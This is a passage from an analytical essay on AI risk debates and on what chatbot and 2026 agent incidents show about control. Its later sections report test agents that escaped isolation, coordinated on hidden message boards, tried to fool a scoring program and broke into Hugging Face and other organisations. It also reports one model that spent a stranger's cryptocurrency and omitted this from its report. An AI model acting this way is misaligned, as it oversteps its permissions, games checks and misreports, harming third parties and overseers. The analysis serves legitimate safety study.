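- more hype and investment in AI
- public debates on policy that technology executives dominate while asking to regulate themselves
- companies that steer discussion towards future risks
- politicians who concentrate on future AI when they propose laws

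The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with real harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. More money could also pay for work on present harms. And academics and people from civil society signed the extinction statement along with executives.

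These doubts about cause and effect are reasonable, though a lack of evidence that the warnings attracted investment doesn't show that they attracted none. Uuk also has a stake in the question because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that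 differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should take immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses less seriously. These were the changes in how people rated immediate harms:

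| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
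| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The adjustment accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Only the first result falls below it, and that result is evidence against distraction. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June.

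The result that best supports the critics is the fall in perceived impact in May, which only just missed the threshold. The fall did not recur in a larger sample in June, but that experiment was not an exact repeat, because all its participants were American and half of those in May were British.

In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. Mowshowitz went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that Hoes had checked the common claim and found it simply untrue. He gave her finding more weight because her phrase "sci-fi doom" suggested she had no sympathy for his side.

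That conclusion is too strong, because the ratings did not force anyone to choose. Participants could give every danger ten out of ten, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The researchers also asked some participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a choice, but they judged the distraction claim by the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, and leaves open whether warnings affect funding, official agendas and regulators' attention.

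The strong version of the claim fits poorly with the evidence from Congress and the news. Senators heard warnings about extinction in 2023 but later concentrated on children and product liability. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk was also a minority theme in news coverage. Neither fact shows what officials or reporters would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Could they support the same rules?

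Some researchers have tried to connect the two sets of concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If false information weakened public trust, for example, a government might find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic. By this argument, work on present harms also helps reduce existential risk. Gilardi reached a similar conclusion from his experiments, telling the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

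DAIR rejected the pause letter but agreed with several of its recommendations, including marking synthetic media and tracing its source. It also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI alone. It didn't want to leave those decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either, and wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say.

Disclosure and liability are the most promising common ground. DAIR wanted builders to be accountable for what their products generate. Mowshowitz wanted companies' share prices to fall when they release systems they haven't tested or made safe. A law requiring companies to publish how they trained and tested a chatbot would give ethics researchers information about data and labour, and safety researchers a record of what the developer knew before launch.

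They would still disagree about when a company had done enough. Training Sydney until it never threatened anyone would mostly resolve Narayanan's complaint about missing guardrails. Karnofsky expected Bing's chatbot to become less strange over time, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance". A polite chatbot would be a better product, but he would still want to know what its developers understood about the underlying model.

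## What did the incidents show about whether AI can be controlled?

Tay, Sydney, Gemini and Grok embarrassed their makers for different reasons, and none of the incidents tested every meaning of control. The table compares one incident from each chatbot. For Grok, it covers only the posts praising Hitler, because the "white genocide" posts and the sexualised pictures had other causes.

| | Tay (2016) | Sydney (2023) | Gemini's pictures (2024) | Grok's Hitler posts (2025) |
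|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | A command that let users dictate posts, perhaps with some learning from users | A model with too little fine-tuning, made worse by long chats | Tuning for variety, applied where variety made no sense | Instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of other posts |
| Who could have prevented it | Microsoft, by trying the command | Microsoft, by following up a complaint from India | Google, by testing historical requests | xAI, by checking the update on hateful threads |
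| Time to correction | About 16 hours after launch | 3 days after Roose's conversation, 86 days after the complaint | Up to three weeks after launch | About 16 hours after the update, according to xAI |
| Output control | Failed when users attacked it | Failed, and Microsoft could not fully say why | Failed because a deliberate preference went too far | Failed because the model went further than its owner wanted |
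| Correction | Worked, by switching Tay off | Worked, by shortening chats | Worked, by stopping all pictures of people | Worked, by removing instructions, though Musk also blamed the model |
| Who decides | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI, whose review process is in dispute | Google, which built in its own preference | xAI and Musk, who wanted a less cautious chatbot |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No |

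Output control failed in all four cases, and a tester could have found each fault by trying something fairly obvious. This is good evidence that the testing was careless, but weaker evidence about what careful testing can achieve, because a fault always looks easy to find once you know where it is. Before launch, a tester has to choose among thousands of strange requests without knowing which ones will cause an incident.

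Correction worked in all four cases too, though crudely, as when Google stopped Gemini from drawing people at all. These chatbots could do little except write or draw, so their good record on loss of control (the bottom row of the table) is almost no evidence about systems that can do more.

### How far should one incident move a belief?

Under Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, new evidence should change a belief according to how much more likely that evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

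Suppose you are 30% confident that a developer tests its chatbots poorly, and that a front-page incident is 90% likely if it does and 10% likely if it tests them well. Out of 1,000 such developers, 300 would test poorly, and 270 of those would have an incident. Of the 700 that test well, 70 would have one. So 270 of the 340 developers with incidents test poorly, and an incident should raise your confidence from 30% to about 79%.

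Suppose you are 30% confident that advanced AI will be hard to control. A chatbot incident might be 90% likely if AI will be hard to control, but it might also be 70% likely if it won't be, since companies in a hurry will release faulty chatbots either way. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, advanced AI would be hard to control in 300, and 270 of those would include an incident. So would 490 of the other 700. AI would therefore be hard to control in 270 of the 760 futures with an incident, so seeing one should raise your confidence only to about 36%.

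These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. People are most likely to dispute the 70%. Someone who thinks chatbots would seldom misbehave in a world where advanced AI is controllable might put it at 30%, and would then end up 56% confident. Much of the argument about Sydney between safety researchers and their critics is over this number.

Similar incidents are not independent evidence, so applying the rule to each one with the original percentages would raise your estimate too much. Four incidents would take it from 30% to 54%. Sydney and Grok both ran on language models that had learned from internet text and tended to match the tone of a conversation. Once you know from Sydney that such models do this, Grok's posts are less surprising whether or not advanced AI will be controllable, so they should change your mind less.

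Launches without incidents are also evidence. With the same invented figures, such a launch is 10% likely if advanced AI will be hard to control and 30% likely if it won't be, so it should lower your confidence that control will be hard from 30% to about 13%. Anyone who counts only the incidents will grow more worried whether or not advanced AI will be hard to control.

### What do the famous transcripts leave out?

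A list of incidents can't show how often a chatbot fails unless we also know how many conversations could have gone wrong, and usually only the company has that number. If a chatbot held ten million conversations a day and one in a million turned nasty, it would produce ten nasty conversations a day. That would be enough for a steady supply of screenshots, although most users would never have such a conversation. A rival that was ten times safer but held ten times as many conversations would produce just as many nasty ones.

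The same problem affects counts of AI systems escaping their operators' control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks such incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. AI systems may have become harder to control, but people may also have been using more of them, or looking harder for incidents after a summer of alarming news.

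Which conversations to count when calculating a failure rate depends on the question. The rate across all conversations is the right one for predicting how someone's next chat is likely to go, but the rate among conversations like Roose's is better for learning what happens when a user pushes hard. If a single failure could do irreversible damage, even a rate of one in a million may be far too high.

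The transcripts that became famous were the strangest of a very large number. Users post the replies that startle them, reporters choose among those posts, and editors pick a line for the headline. How strange a chatbot's strangest reply is depends on how many replies it has given as well as on what the chatbot is like, just as the tallest person in a city of a million will be taller than the tallest in a village of a hundred, even if the average height is the same. Dull failures, such as a slightly wrong summary of a medical leaflet, get left out, although they may do more harm.

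The chatbot transcripts don't establish malice, although some people read the hostile text as a sign of it. Microsoft could deal with Sydney in days because it ran the chatbot on its own computers and because users published their conversations. Others take this quick response as evidence that controlling AI is easy, but a system that works out of public view wouldn't have users publishing what it does.

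### What happened at Hugging Face?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, use networks and work through a long task without a person directing each step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more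 than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The 700 agents that took part in the attack were only a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they wrote that the scoring program would also check how they got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. According to METR, this led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's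 version of the test did not check how the agents got their answers, so these efforts gained them nothing.

Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were after solutions. METR's account seems more likely, because OpenAI itself says that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct answer. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

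In their written reasoning, many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead when a different agent posted a message telling it to.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, but the people in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were. Agents had a new board running on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, and then attacked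 OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

METR's report is the best independent evidence, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. Their remit did not include judging how good OpenAI's safeguards were.

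### Did it happen to anyone else?

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did have access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

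The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but then went back to believing that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three accidents are not an experiment. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

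The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

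| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common | About 700 agents, out of tens of thousands | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | The agents found a way out | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Time before the operator noticed | About 8 days from the start of the attack | About three months for the earliest case | About three days |
| Response after noticing | Began stopping the runs the same day | Stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day | Stopped the runs within about an hour |

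Unlike most chatbot incidents, these cases come from a known number of runs, but the rates still aren't comparable. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters to see the worst the models could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale. The rate also varied by model. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

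The disclosures aren't fully independent either. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's report and AISI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both AISI's and OpenAI's. All three organisations were also testing whether models could hack, which made hacking more likely.

Later cases weaken that excuse. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into live systems when asked to look up public data. A model that ran out of funds during a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

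### Which beliefs about chatbots do the agents support?

Sydney convinced some people that developers can't reliably predict what their systems will do, and that was true of these agents too. AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, says it did not anticipate how far its agents would go. The belief that companies miss early warnings has even stronger support. Somebody at OpenAI had the information, but it did not reach anyone who could use it, and the same thing happened at Microsoft with Deepa Gupta's complaint.

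The incidents give much less support to the belief that a hostile machine is hiding behind the text. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it was judging its own product. METR found that when agents wrote about tampering with their records, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. At a September Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI", METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

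But these agents were closer to rogue than Sydney was. They kept working around obstacles for days, and newly launched ones rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it. OpenAI also found that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. A system can pursue an aim persistently without malice and without anyone having chosen that aim.

Threatening language has been a poor guide to dangerous behaviour. Sydney wrote about hacking a user but had no means of doing so, whereas the agents of 2026 hacked several organisations without any conflict with a user. Models can also produce harmful output without acting on it. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. What models write can still be useful evidence. OpenAI says its current program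 for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running then. That claim may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

The agent incidents count most against the belief that a company can always fix a problem quickly. All three organisations responded within a day of noticing, much as Microsoft had with Sydney, but they took from three days to three months to notice. Neither Microsoft's limit on conversations nor OpenAI's repair in early July changed the models themselves. Microsoft's limit mostly worked, but OpenAI's repair failed immediately.

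Even detecting an escape quickly may not be enough to control it. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint describes another escape on 20 September. The state alleges, though no court has tested the claim, that OpenAI detected this escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

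The July break-in was a loss of control as a United Nations scientific panel uses the term, for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI plainly failed to direct and constrain its agents. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, also calls it a significant loss of control. The case comes much closer than any of the chatbot incidents to meeting the stricter definition used for Sydney. The agents certainly acted against their operators' intentions, but whether OpenAI could readily stop them is harder to say. It did stop them once it understood what was happening, and its account mentions no agent that resisted. But it couldn't stop activity it hadn't noticed, and the one deliberate repair before it understood the problem had failed.

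The break-in is therefore better evidence than Sydney that advanced AI will be hard to control, though it is easy to overstate how much better. If such a break-in were three times as likely in a world where advanced AI is hard to control as in one where it isn't (another invented figure), a 30% belief would rise to 56%. The test conditions lower that ratio, because OpenAI had left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. It later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test, so much of what went wrong was a failure to use existing protection. But such protection limits what a badly aligned model can do without correcting what it pursues. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the match between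 what a model pursues and what its developers intend) as of security.

The Gemini and Grok incidents had raised the question of who decides how an AI system behaves, and the agent incidents raise the question of who finds out when it misbehaves. OpenAI chose to run its tests without the usual safeguards, and Hugging Face had no say in that decision. METR could investigate only questions it had agreed on with OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators that there had been more than 80. Chatbot users publish the strangest things they see, so the public hears disproportionately about odd cases. When agents work inside a company, the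 company sees their failures first and may be able to keep them secret.
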